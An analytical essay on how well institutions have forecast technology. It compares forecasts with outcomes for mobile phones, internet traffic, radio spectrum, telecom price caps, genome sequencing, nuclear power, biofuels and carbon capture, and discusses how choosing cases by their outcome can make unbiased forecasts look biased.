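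The most accurate 1995 forecast in the table below came from simple arithmetic. In *The Continuing Expansion of World Wireless Subscribers*, Shosteck (1995) calculated the number of subscribers at annual growth rates of 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The 50% rate, which was the actual growth rate at the time, gave 625 million.

| Made in | Forecaster | Quantity in 2000 | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
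| Early 1980s | AT&T | US subscribers | 0.9 million | 109.5 million | −4.80 |
| 1991–92 | Motorola | World subscribers | 100 million | 725 million | −1.98 |
| 1995 | Motorola | World subscribers | 200 million | 725 million | −1.29 |
| 1995 | ITU | World subscribers | 260 million | 725 million | −1.03 |
| 1995 | Ericsson | World subscribers | 350 million | 725 million | −0.73 |
| 1995 | EMCI | US subscribers | 80 million | 109.5 million | −0.31 |
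| 1995 | Shosteck, at the current growth rate | World subscribers | 625 million | 725 million | −0.15 |
| 2000 | Experts cited by the White House | World subscribers | over 600 million | 725 million | about −0.19 |

Later forecasts had smaller errors, but mostly because they covered fewer years. Motorola's 1991–92 forecast was too low by 0.22 to 0.25 log units for each year of its horizon. Its 1995 forecast of the same quantity for the same date was too low by 0.26 a year. The company had updated its starting point but still underestimated growth by about as much as before. Koomey found the same pattern in the IEA's solar projections.

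Shosteck came close to the right number, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected growth to continue because developing countries would connect fixed telephones by radio instead of copper wire, and he was selling a study of that market. The growth came mostly from mobile phones, and the ITU credited competition and prepaid cards for much of it in poorer countries. His preferred forecast was also a wide range, from 400 million to 800 million. Still, his calculation shows that forecasters in 1995 could have used public data to produce a much better forecast than the ITU's.

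Kelly's paper may explain why the ITU expected a slowdown. He wrote that growth rates in most consumer markets rise and then decline, but that mobile growth had dipped and then picked up again from early 1993. He called this a "double peak" and attributed it to digital networks, additional spectrum, new competitors, lower prices and a shift from business customers to households. He also thought that growth was starting to slow outside Asia and the Pacific. A forecaster who saw a second peak would expect a decline after it, but most of the causes Kelly listed continued for years.

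It was also hard to guess where the number of mobile phones would level off. Fixed telephones generally levelled off at about one for every two people, which must have seemed a reasonable limit for mobile phones as well. But by 2000 Taiwan already had four mobile phones for every five people. Choosing a different curve does not solve the problem, because forecasters have at least 29 models of how products spread and none suits every case, according to a talk summarised by Ponder in *Adjusting Forecasting Methods to the Needs of the Telecommunication Sector*.

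According to Kelly, low forecasts led to poor planning of network capacity, handset shortages and inadequate estimates of spectrum needs. Networks in Los Angeles and New York had severe capacity problems in the late 1980s, which Hausman attributed to the small amount of spectrum the FCC had set aside. He also said that demand had been considerably greater than any operator's or manufacturer's forecast he had seen. But strong demand also let most operators meet their business targets easily, as Kelly noted. Some of the caution may therefore have been deliberate, because an operator that forecast low risked congestion but was less likely to miss its targets.

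### Internet traffic and the claim that it doubled every 100 days

While mobile forecasters were expecting growth to slow, much of the telecom industry believed that internet traffic was growing several times faster than it was. From the mid-1990s until 2000, executives, officials and journalists repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. *How important is accurate telecom forecasting?*, a 2011 post on the blog of SAS, which sells forecasting software, describes its writer's memory of hearing the claim in about a hundred presentations and never hearing anyone question it.

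Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, did question the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. He studied traffic data from the core of the internet and concluded that it was doubling at most once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6-fold in a year. A forecast using that rate would be 6.3 times as high as one using annual doubling after one year, and almost 250 times as high after three.

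The ITU's mobile forecasters knew the current growth rate but wrongly expected it to fall, whereas network planners started with the wrong current rate and compounded the error by extending it. The planners could have checked their rate against Odlyzko's findings, which he published in several journals during the boom.

SAS links the claim to the crash that followed, in which telecom companies and their suppliers lost over a trillion dollars in market value and more than 500,000 jobs. The claim cannot explain all of these losses, because technology shares of every kind fell at the same time. The unused optical fibre is more direct evidence of the claim's effect. Companies had laid it for traffic that did not arrive, and some of it was still idle in 2011.

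Mobile operators also bet heavily on data. European operators spent $105 billion on licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which would carry high-speed internet access. That equalled 38% of worldwide mobile revenue in 2000. The ITU remarked in 2001 that operators must be gambling on every mobile subscriber becoming an internet user. About 50 million phones could then use WAP, an early system for browsing the web, but fewer than 5 million people used it.

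The optimism had some basis, because Japan's i-mode service had gained 22 million users by March 2001. Most people with a mobile phone eventually used it to go online, so the operators were wrong mainly about when this would happen. In late 2002 AT&T Wireless cut its planned 3G launch from 13 cities to four and delayed it to the end of 2004. Licence prices are an imperfect guide to what operators expected, because a company may overpay to avoid being shut out of its own market.

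### Spectrum needs and the slowdown in mobile data

To turn a traffic forecast into an amount of radio spectrum, regulators use a calculation that in its simplest form is

B = T / (s × n)

where B is the spectrum needed in hertz, T is the traffic per square kilometre at the busiest time in bits per second, s is the number of bits per second that a cell can carry with each hertz, and n is the number of cells per square kilometre. Suppose a city centre produces 20 billion bits per second per square kilometre, and has ten cells in that area that each carry 2 bits per second per hertz. It then needs 1,000 megahertz (MHz). If engineers double either the efficiency of the cells or their number, it needs 500 MHz.

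Pessimism about technology makes forecasts of spectrum needs too high, whereas it made forecasts of subscribers too low. A study by the Government of Canada (1990) found that, with existing technology, the spectrum needed in the 1990s would greatly exceed what the government could reasonably allocate. The study therefore assumed that more efficient equipment would arrive and, because nobody knew when, did the calculation for two arrival dates five years apart.

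The ITU published worldwide estimates of spectrum needs in 2006 and December 2013. The industry group 4G Americas cited the first as a recommendation of 1,300 MHz by 2015. The second put the need at up to 1,960 MHz by 2020 in places with high demand. *Spectrum demand projections* (Youell, October 2014) reported on new research that found the second estimate was at least 100 times too high. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and others replied that the ITU's figures allowed for peak demand.

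The criticism cannot be right if it refers to the final figure of 1,960 MHz, because a hundredth of that is less than 20 MHz, and the FCC had already given cellular operators 50 MHz in each US market by 1986. It is more plausible if it refers to the traffic the ITU assumed per square kilometre. The GSMA's reply is fair in principle, because a network has to cope with its busiest hour, but a peak can hardly explain a factor of 100 if the ITU's figures were meant to describe ordinary city centres.

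Nobody observes how much spectrum a network "needs", so these estimates cannot be compared directly with an outcome. Operators that get less spectrum build more cells, move traffic to Wi-Fi or let the service slow down. By 2013 Latin American countries had allocated only 21% of the 1,300 MHz, according to 4G Americas, which used the gap to argue for more. The consultancy LS Telcom found that only 540 MHz was commercially usable in the Americas. Mobile broadband spread there anyway, but that does not show how much better or cheaper it would have been with more spectrum.

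Traffic, by contrast, can be measured. In February 2011 the equipment maker Cisco forecast that mobile data traffic would grow 26-fold from 2010 to 2015, or 92% a year. By Cisco's own later estimates it grew about 16-fold, or 73% a year, a log error of about +0.5. Cisco had expected growth to slow from the 159% it reported for 2010, but growth slowed more than it expected.

The method Shosteck used to beat the ITU in 1995, assuming that the current growth rate would continue, would have done much worse here. Growth of 159% a year would have multiplied traffic by more than 116 over the five years, about seven times too much.

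The slowdown has continued. In late 2025 Ericsson, another equipment maker, estimated that mobile data traffic was growing about 20% a year. At that rate traffic takes nearly four years to double, compared with just over one year at the rate Cisco had forecast. Demand may pick up again, as mobile subscriptions did in 1993, if people start using phones in new ways. But a regulator who planned for the growth rates of 2010 would by now have set aside far more spectrum than operators could use.

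### Productivity forecasts inside price caps

Telecom regulators also make forecasts when they limit prices. Under a price cap, a phone company may change its prices each year by no more than

inflation − X

where X, the productivity factor, is the regulator's estimate of how fast the company's costs will fall relative to prices in general. Inflation already reflects productivity gains in the rest of the economy, so X should count only the difference. If a phone company's productivity grows by 5% a year, the economy's grows by 1%, and both pay the same increases for labour and equipment, X should be 4%. If the regulator sets it at 2%, prices fall more slowly than costs and the company keeps the difference.

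The FCC twice raised the productivity factor, X, in its cap on what large local phone companies charged long-distance carriers for access to their networks. When the cap began in 1991, X was 3.3%, or 4.3% for companies that wanted to keep more of their profits. In 1995 the FCC offered a choice of 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.3%, and in 1997 it imposed 6.5% on all the companies. The 3.3% and 6.5% figures each include half a percentage point to give customers a share of the gains. Without it, the basic estimate rose from 2.8% to 6.0%.

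After inflation, a $100 charge falls to about $85 in five years if X is 3.3%, and to about $71 if X is 6.5%. If the higher figure was right all along, the original cap would have allowed prices to be 18% too high after five years.

The two revisions went in the same direction, which is the pattern Nordhaus's test is meant to detect, and they imply that the FCC had at first underestimated how fast costs would fall. But there were only two revisions, and X was never purely a forecast. Price caps are meant to encourage companies to cut costs faster than they otherwise would, so some of the later productivity growth may have resulted from the cap. X also determined how much money moved between local and long-distance companies, and both sides fought over it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately justified the 6.5%. The following year the FCC adopted a plan negotiated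 within the industry, in which X was used to bring charges down to agreed levels and was no longer an estimate of productivity.

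## Genome sequencing plans compared with actual costs and data volumes

Nobody appears to have audited genomics forecasts systematically, as Lopez and colleagues did for the IEA's Outlooks. Genome planners never issued a yearly outlook that forecast the same quantities each time, so there are no successive editions to compare or revisions to test. They left a few one-off budgets, cost targets and extrapolations, some of which are famous because they were so wrong. These can show how far planners missed on particular occasions, but they are much weaker evidence than the energy record and cannot establish a systematic bias.

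Several of the best-known numbers are also targets, so meeting them may reflect a funder's spending more than its foresight.

### The Human Genome Project

Sequencing the human genome means reading its roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, in order. Scientists first seriously discussed sequencing all of it in 1985. Within about a year, the estimated cost rose over a series of workshops from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a committee of biologists recommended that the US government quickly build up to $200 million a year in additional funding.

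The Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* described a 15-year project and reported that the government was spending about $30 million that year. At $200 million a year, the project would cost $3 billion. In the US Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project*, the department's advisers proposed starting at $40 million a year and reaching $200 million over five years. If the budget rose in equal steps and then stayed at $200 million, 15 years would cost $2.6 billion.

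The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost $2.7 billion, according to *From Omics to Multi-Omics*. This is close to the planned cost, although the two figures are in the prices of different years. But a public project mostly spends what its funders give it, so its total cost is a poor test of forecasting. The planners were really predicting how much sequence the money would buy, and how soon. The project finished about two years early, though Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *The 1% gift to humanity* that many sequences were still missing.

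The $3 billion budget covered maps of the genome, studies of other organisms, new technology, and centres for storing data and DNA as well as sequencing, so dividing it by 3 billion bases to get $1 a base does not give the sequencing cost the planners expected. The committee was counting on sequencing to become much cheaper. It wrote that the necessary technology did not yet exist, wanted each part of the project to have the potential for 5- to 10-fold improvements, and advised against setting up large sequencing centres until the methods were better.

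Later cost targets proved too cautious. The project's plan for 1998–2003 aimed for 500 million finished bases a year at less than $0.25 each. By November 2002 its laboratories were producing over 1,400 million a year at less than $0.09 each. The Joint Genome Institute, the Department of Energy's sequencing centre, similarly aimed to cut its cost from $0.50 a base in 1999 to $0.20 in 2003. The planners probably underestimated how fast costs would fall, but they may also have chosen targets they were confident laboratories could meet.

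### The $1,000 genome

In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began funding new sequencing methods, with an ambitious target of a $1,000 genome within ten years. By the institute's figures, a genome then cost about $20 million, so the cost had to fall 20,000-fold, or about 63% a year. It had been falling by about 42% a year since 2001, and at that rate a genome would have cost around $80,000 in 2014.

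The field reached the target almost on time. *Big Data* (Stephens, Lee and colleagues, 2015) put the cost at about $1,000. Much of the fall came in one year, when sequencing centres replaced the old Sanger method with machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel. In the institute's cost series, a genome cost about $7.1 million in October 2007 and about $340,000 a year later. If costs had halved every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, that drop would have taken nearly nine years.

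The cost of each base fell even more that year, about 100-fold. But the new machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together. NHGRI therefore assumes that most of these machines must read the whole genome 30 times, compared with six times for the old method, so the cost of a genome fell only about 21-fold.

The decline slowed after 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, gives a cost of $95 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022, the latest figure. The cost therefore fell by half in the seven years after 2015, or about 9% a year, slightly slower than the long-run decline for solar modules. If it had kept falling at its average rate for 2001–2015, a genome would have cost about $3 by 2022.

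Liu and colleagues credit the institute's 2004 grants with the new machines and the fall in cost. Several of them work for BGI or MGI, which are Chinese sequencing companies, and their article asks for a new publicly funded project. The cost series cannot show whether the grants caused the fall, because companies were investing in sequencing at the same time.

The series also covers only part of what a genome costs. It includes staff, chemicals, utilities, overheads, the first stage of data processing and submitting data to a public database, and it spreads the price of the machines over three years. It leaves out computers, quality control, project management, the development of new methods and software, and nearly all of the analysis, including identifying and interpreting a person's genetic variants. Since January 2008, the figures have been based on the assumption that laboratories can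 compare their data with an existing human genome, which takes less sequencing than assembling a new one from scratch.

These omissions mattered little when sequencing cost millions of dollars, but they now matter a great deal to a hospital. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* puts sequencing alone at $200 to $600 per genome and a complete clinical test at about $3,400. Even if sequencing became free, the test would cost at least $2,800. A health service that budgeted only for the sequencing would underestimate the cost of the test by a factor of 6 to 17.

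### When sequencing outran the archives

The fall in sequencing costs after 2007 caused trouble for the public archives that store sequence data. Illumina, the main maker of sequencing machines, dates the $10,000 genome to 2010 in its *25 greatest impacts in 25 years* (2023). At that price, about 700 genomes could be sequenced for what one had cost in late 2007, and storage budgets did not grow nearly as fast. In early 2011 the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) announced that it would phase out its Sequence Read Archive because of budget constraints. The National Institutes of Health later decided to keep the archive open.

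In *The future of DNA sequence archiving*, Cochrane, Cook and Birney (2012) proposed compressing some data more heavily than others, depending on how easily somebody could repeat the experiment and whether the sample was still available. Archives at that time preserved every submission in equal detail. Under the proposal, data from a bacterium that any laboratory can grow could lose more detail than data from a tumour sample that no longer exists. As sequencing gets cheaper, repeating an experiment makes more sense than storing all of its data.

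By 2020 the public archives in the United States, Europe and Japan held more than 9 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration*. NCBI had moved its archive to commercial cloud services, which offer cheaper storage for rarely used data. It was also starting to offer files without quality scores, which record how reliable each base is but aren't used in some analyses.

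The archives' data had grown about tenfold in four years, and their managers expected the same growth to continue. That forecast seems to have been too high. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) reports 67 petabases of public data in January 2025 (a petabase is a million billion bases). The files used in the study took up about half a byte per base, which would make the total around 35 petabytes, compared with the 90 petabytes that tenfold growth would have produced. The conversion is crude because archives use several file formats, but it gives a log error of about +0.9.

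Karasikov and colleagues also found that the European archive was doubling only about every 45 months, whereas tenfold growth in four years means doubling every 14 months. *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025* describes submissions as still accelerating, with over 16 petabytes arriving in 2024. This is compatible with slow doubling because the institute already held about 107 petabytes, mostly genomic, so even a record 16 petabytes increased the total by only 15%.

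### The 2015 forecast for 2025

Stephens and colleagues wanted biologists to start planning for the data they would have in 2025. They estimated that the world's machines could sequence more than 35 petabases a year in 2015, and that the total amount of sequence data had been doubling about every seven months. If this continued, they wrote, sequencing would approach 1 zettabase (a million petabases) a year by 2025. They also considered doubling every 12 months, which was Illumina's estimate at the time, and every 18 months.

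With a doubling time of d months, the number of petabases a year after ten years is

35 × 2^(120/d)

The best figures for actual output come from Illumina and cover only its own machines. Those machines produced more than 480 petabases in 2024, or about 5 million human genomes, according to the chief executive's presentation to investors (reported in Proffitt, *Illumina at JPM*, 2025). For 2025, Illumina's *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2026) gives a rate of more than ten genomes a minute, which is about 5.3 million a year, or 505 petabases.

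| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Petabases a year in 2025 | Forecast ÷ Illumina's output | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | 5,070,000 | 10,000 | +9.2 |
| 8 months | 33,000-fold | 1,150,000 | 2,270 | +7.7 |
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 35,800 | 71 | +4.3 |
| 18 months | 102-fold | 3,560 | 7 | +2.0 |
| 31 months | 15-fold | 512 | 1 | 0.0 |

Increasing the doubling time from seven months to eight cuts the ten-year result by more than three-quarters. The table also shows that 35 petabases doubling every seven months would reach about 5 zettabases, five times the published forecast. Reaching 1 zettabase requires a doubling time of slightly over eight months.

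The comparison somewhat overstates the forecast's error. Other companies make sequencing machines too, but even if they matched Illumina's output, the 18-month curve would still be too high by a factor of 3.5. More importantly, the 35 petabases measured what machines could produce, and laboratories do not run them all the time. Illumina placed 91 of its NovaSeq X machines with customers in the last quarter of 2024. The most powerful version can sequence over 20,000 genomes a year, so those machines could have added capacity for up to 1.8 million genomes a year, more than a third of what all Illumina machines produced in 2024. World capacity may therefore be several times actual output. That could make the 18-month curve roughly correct, but the two faster curves would still be too high.

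The starting point was also unusual because one new product provided most of the world's estimated capacity. Sixteen of Illumina's X-Ten systems, at about 2 petabases a year each, accounted for some 32 of the 35 petabases. To keep up a seven-month doubling time, manufacturers would have had to make similar leaps repeatedly.

Stephens and colleagues also estimated that between 100 million and 2 billion people could have their genomes sequenced by 2025. They reasoned that perhaps a quarter of people in developed countries, and half that share elsewhere, might be sequenced. But their upper figure is a quarter of the 8 billion people they expected in the world, so it applies the developed-country share to everyone.

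Nobody keeps a worldwide count of people whose genomes have been sequenced. Illumina put the number at nearly 4 million in April 2023. If its customers had then used every machine only for human genomes, at 5.3 million a year, the total would have reached about 19 million by the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the forecast's lower end. The real number on Illumina machines must be well below that, because laboratories also use them to sequence tumours, microbes and RNA. Counting people who have had only their exome sequenced (the 1–2% of the genome that codes for proteins) would raise the total, since an exome needs much less sequencing. Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *The average individual genome*, say only that "many millions" of people have had their genome or exome sequenced.

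National plans were also too optimistic. Stephens and colleagues cited an American plan to sequence a million people within a few years, which became the All of Us programme. By June 2026 All of Us had released just over 535,000 genomes, and NIH (2026) described it as the world's largest database linking genomes to health records. The million was a target, so the shortfall may come from slow recruitment or limited money as much as from poor foresight. But Stephens and colleagues used such plans as evidence for their forecast, which made the forecast more optimistic.

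Their storage forecast has the same error. They expected human genomes to need 2 to 40 exabytes a year by 2025 (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes), which is about 20 gigabytes for each genome they forecast at both ends of the range. At that size, everything Illumina's machines produced in 2025 would fit in about 0.1 exabytes, or less than 0.3 in the bulkier format that Karasikov and colleagues used. The lower end of the forecast was therefore too high by a factor of roughly 7 to 19.

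Archive totals are consistent with this. The European institute held about 123 petabytes at the end of 2024 and China's main family of archives held 60, according to *The GSA Family in 2025*. Together they held less than 0.2 exabytes, accumulated over many years. However, archives hold only part of the world's data. In 2015 the US archive had 3.6 petabases, while 20 large institutions together were using more than 100 petabytes of storage.

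Stephens and colleagues had said that sequencing on this scale would require the cost of a genome to fall from $1,000 by at least another factor of 10 to 100. By 2022 it had fallen by a factor of two in the institute's series, or five by Illumina's advertised price of $200. Cost was probably not the only obstacle, since much of a clinical test's price comes from other work. Stephens and colleagues also warned that growth was harder to predict further into the future, and wrote that these numbers of genomes "could" be sequenced. But they were asking people to plan data centres around their projections, and a planner who built for even the lower end would have had far too much storage.

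In *Where Next for Genetics and Genomics?*, also published in 2015, the geneticist Peter Donnelly wrote that a billion people might have had their genomes sequenced within 15 years. Even from a base of 19 million at the end of 2025, reaching a billion by 2030 would take more than a fiftyfold increase in five years. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed that the world organise a second Human Genome Project to sequence 80 million people, with companies pledging to charge $99 or less per genome. That target is lower than Stephens and colleagues' lowest forecast for 2025.

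## Forecasts that were too high, and the risk of picking cases by outcome

The 2015 forecasts of genome data and the ITU's 2013 estimate of spectrum needs were probably both too high, so institutions are not always too cautious about technology. Nuclear power is a stronger counterexample because official bodies overestimated it in successive editions of their forecasts, much as the IEA underestimated solar.

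### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is separate from the IEA, promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. According to Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, the agency forecast in 1975 that the world would most likely have 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, close to 40% of all generating capacity, and at most 5,300 GW. A few months earlier, the US Atomic Energy Commission had forecast between 2,450 and 3,950 GW.

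World nuclear capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025), and lower in 2000. The IAEA's most likely figure for 2000 was therefore more than nine times too high. That figure left out mainland China, so excluding China from the actual total as well would make the error slightly larger.

The IAEA cut its forecast of nuclear capacity repeatedly, but never by enough. By 1980 it expected 1,030 to 1,650 GW in 2000. Between 1980 and 1987 it cut its low estimate for 2000 by roughly another 300 GW. In 1989 Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues, most of whom worked for the IAEA, wrote in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* that actual growth had "consistently been lower than repeated forecasts". Even the low estimate from 1987 was 503 GW for 2005, a third more than the world had in 2024.

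US forecasts for 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Every revision was upward until 1971 and downward after that, a pattern Nordhaus's test detects. The United States still had only 95 GW at the end of 1988.

Goodman and Krymm knew that nuclear forecasts had been unreliable, and called them "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". They listed obstacles including finance, licensing and public acceptance. But the economic case for nuclear power looked overwhelming after the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74. By their figures, a reactor's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years.

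The same oil shock also slowed the growth of electricity demand in industrial countries from about 7% a year to about 3%. Over 25 years, demand would grow 5.4-fold at the old rate but 2.1-fold at the new one, so a forecaster who expected the old rate to continue would have been too high by a factor of 2.6 for that reason alone. The rest of the error, a factor of nearly four, must have other causes. Semenov and colleagues pointed to public fears about nuclear power as well as weak demand.

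The IAEA is now raising its projections again. In its September 2025 projections, nuclear capacity reaches 992 GW by 2050 in the high case and rises 50% from its 2024 level in the low case. The high case requires growth of about 3.8% a year and the low case about 1.6%, but capacity grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1988 and 2024. Reactors under construction would add 64 GW, about a third of the increase in the low case, not counting closures of old ones.

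### Biofuels and carbon capture

Other well-known overestimates were laws or targets, which makes them weaker evidence about forecasting. In 2007 the US Congress required fuel suppliers to use 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2022, including 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant material such as grass, wood and crop waste. Suppliers missed the overall requirement every year from 2014 to 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025).

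The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, lowered the cellulosic targets for 2021 and 2022 in *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022). The EPA now requires 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027, less than a tenth of what Congress wanted by 2022. BioCycle (2026) links the programme's growth to gas from landfills and organic waste, so even these volumes depend partly on something other than the liquid fuel most people associate with the mandate.

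The EPA also has to predict production when it sets each year's requirement. In July 2023 it projected that producers would make the equivalent of 1.09 billion gallons in 2024. They fell short, and EPA (2025) waived part of that year's requirement. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) waived part of the 2025 requirement too. So more than fifteen years after Congress passed the law, the EPA was still too optimistic, even when forecasting only a year or two ahead.

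Carbon capture, which takes carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and stores it underground, also fell far behind official plans. IEA's *Technology Roadmap* (2009) describes a path from a handful of large projects to more than 3,000 by 2050. IEA's *Low-carbon energy technology roadmaps* (2009) gives a milestone of 100 projects for 2020. The G8 governments aimed more modestly to launch 20 new projects by 2010 and have them running by 2020.

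The governments launched their 20 carbon capture projects on time, but the Australia Institute's *Sunk costs* (2020) counted only 12 new ones in operation. The institute argues against relying on carbon capture for electricity, but its count is easy to check. A capacity forecast based on announcements in 2010 would have been much too high. Elder and colleagues make a similar complaint that energy modellers trusted hydrogen too much.

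The table below uses outcomes for nuclear power and biofuel from after the target date, when both were higher than on that date, so their log errors are minimums. The carbon capture error is slightly overstated because the 12 projects exclude the few already running.

| Published | Institution | Type | Quantity | Figure | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Forecast (low end) | World nuclear capacity, 2000 | 2,450 GW | 377 GW (2024) | +1.87 |
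| 1975 | IAEA | Forecast | World nuclear capacity, 2000 | 3,600 GW | 377 GW (2024) | +2.26 |
| 1980 | IAEA | Forecast (range) | World nuclear capacity, 2000 | 1,030–1,650 GW | 377 GW (2024) | +1.01 to +1.48 |
| 1987 | IAEA | Forecast (low end) | World nuclear capacity, 2005 | 503 GW | 377 GW (2024) | +0.29 |
| 2007 | US Congress | Mandate | US cellulosic biofuel, 2022 | 16 billion gallons | 1.21 billion gallons (required in 2025) | +2.58 |
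| 2009 | IEA | Target | Carbon capture projects, 2020 | 100 | 12 new projects | about +2.1 |

These errors are as large as the IEA's worst errors on solar. The IEA was also too optimistic about carbon capture while being too pessimistic about solar, so a general distrust of new technology cannot explain both.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Researchers study forecasts of solar power and mobile phones because those technologies grew enormously. Choosing cases by the result one is trying to explain, known as selection on the outcome, can make unbiased forecasts look biased.

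Suppose ten new technologies each have 1 GW installed. Each has a 20% chance of growing rapidly to 100 GW in ten years, and will otherwise reach 10 GW. A forecaster who knows these odds but cannot tell which technologies will succeed publishes the average for each one:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 GW

On average, two of the ten grow rapidly, and there is an 89% chance that at least one does. The forecasts are too low by a factor of 3.6 for those two and too high by a factor of 2.8 for the other eight. In gigawatts the errors cancel, because two shortfalls of 72 GW equal eight excesses of 18 GW. But few people will write papers about the eight technologies that never took off, and someone who audits only the successes will find that every forecast was too low.

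The forecaster could instead publish the most likely outcome, 10 GW for each technology. Eight forecasts would then be exactly right and two would be too low by a factor of ten. Even an audit of all ten would find the forecasts too low on average, although the forecaster had judged the odds perfectly. This matters for agencies that publish a single central case, which can leave out an unlikely boom that would greatly raise the average.

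Nuclear power and carbon capture have the opposite problem as examples, since they are famous for disappointing people. Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few hand-picked successes or failures. It would be fairer to collect old forecasts and score all of them.

### Reviews of many forecasts

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, made one of the best-known collections of technology forecasts, a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" to arrive by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a baffling mistake. About 45% had come true. The successes included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts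 to homes, and the failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. Mainly because of this second list, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads the first as predictions with a probability above 83% each. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were far too optimistic about technology.

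Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test on a broader collection. They counted a forecast as successful only if its timing error was within 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Forecasts in government documents did about as well as those from other sources, and forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

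Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, mostly by governments or international bodies. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she could check 435 forecasts, of which 35% succeeded. She again found no overall tendency to predict events too early or too late.

That result is seriously limited because an error in years can be measured only for events that eventually happen. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis had come true at any date, so the timing comparison left out the other 44%. Some of those concerned population or the economy, where a miss is weak evidence of technological optimism, but a forecast of a technology that never arrives is about as clear an overestimate as possible.

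Picking cases by outcome can reverse the apparent direction of a bias, as it does with 58 forecasts from surveys of experts. Nearly all of them came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The predicted events that did happen came, on average, about six years earlier than the experts had expected, so judged on those events alone, the experts were too cautious. But 39 of the 58 forecasts had not come true at all, and on those the experts were mostly too optimistic.

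The highest success rate comes from military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from the 1990s. Their sources were a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and an Army project. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions, and the average accuracy was 76%. The two researchers repeated the finding for NATO in Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

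| Review | Forecasts | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Experts judged that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many sources | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts in six fields | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 35% (technology only: 37%) |
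| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted for 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from the tests used to judge the forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if there was a working prototype, a product on sale or experimental use in any country. They also accepted early arrivals, so a weapon forecast for 2020 counted as a success even if it appeared in 2001. With a few exceptions, such as predictions that laser weapons would not be available, a forecast could fail only by being too optimistic. The researchers acknowledged that they had not looked for important technologies that nobody predicted, which would be evidence of excessive caution.

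Albright's review has the same limitation. A forecaster who predicted in 1967 that businesses would use computers everywhere was right without predicting how many they would buy. An energy agency could likewise correctly predict that solar panels would be in commercial use in 2025 and still underestimate installations by a factor of six. These reviews provide good evidence that forecasters often expect inventions that arrive late or never, but very little evidence about whether institutions underestimate the growth of technologies that already exist.

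Computing improved fastest in these studies, yet it was also among the easiest fields to forecast. Albright found that about 80% of predictions about computers and communications were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Generous tests may account for part of this, because a fast-improving technology is more likely to pass any given threshold by the deadline. But Fye and colleagues, whose test penalised early arrivals, also found better forecasts for computers and robots. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its steady improvement and falling costs were already visible in 1967. If so, forecasters who pay attention to the trend can still predict a fast-improving technology well.

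### Errors that continued after the trend was visible

Selecting cases by outcome can easily explain why the first forecast for a successful technology was too low. It is a much weaker explanation when the fifth or tenth forecast is also too low, because by then the forecaster has seen the technology grow.

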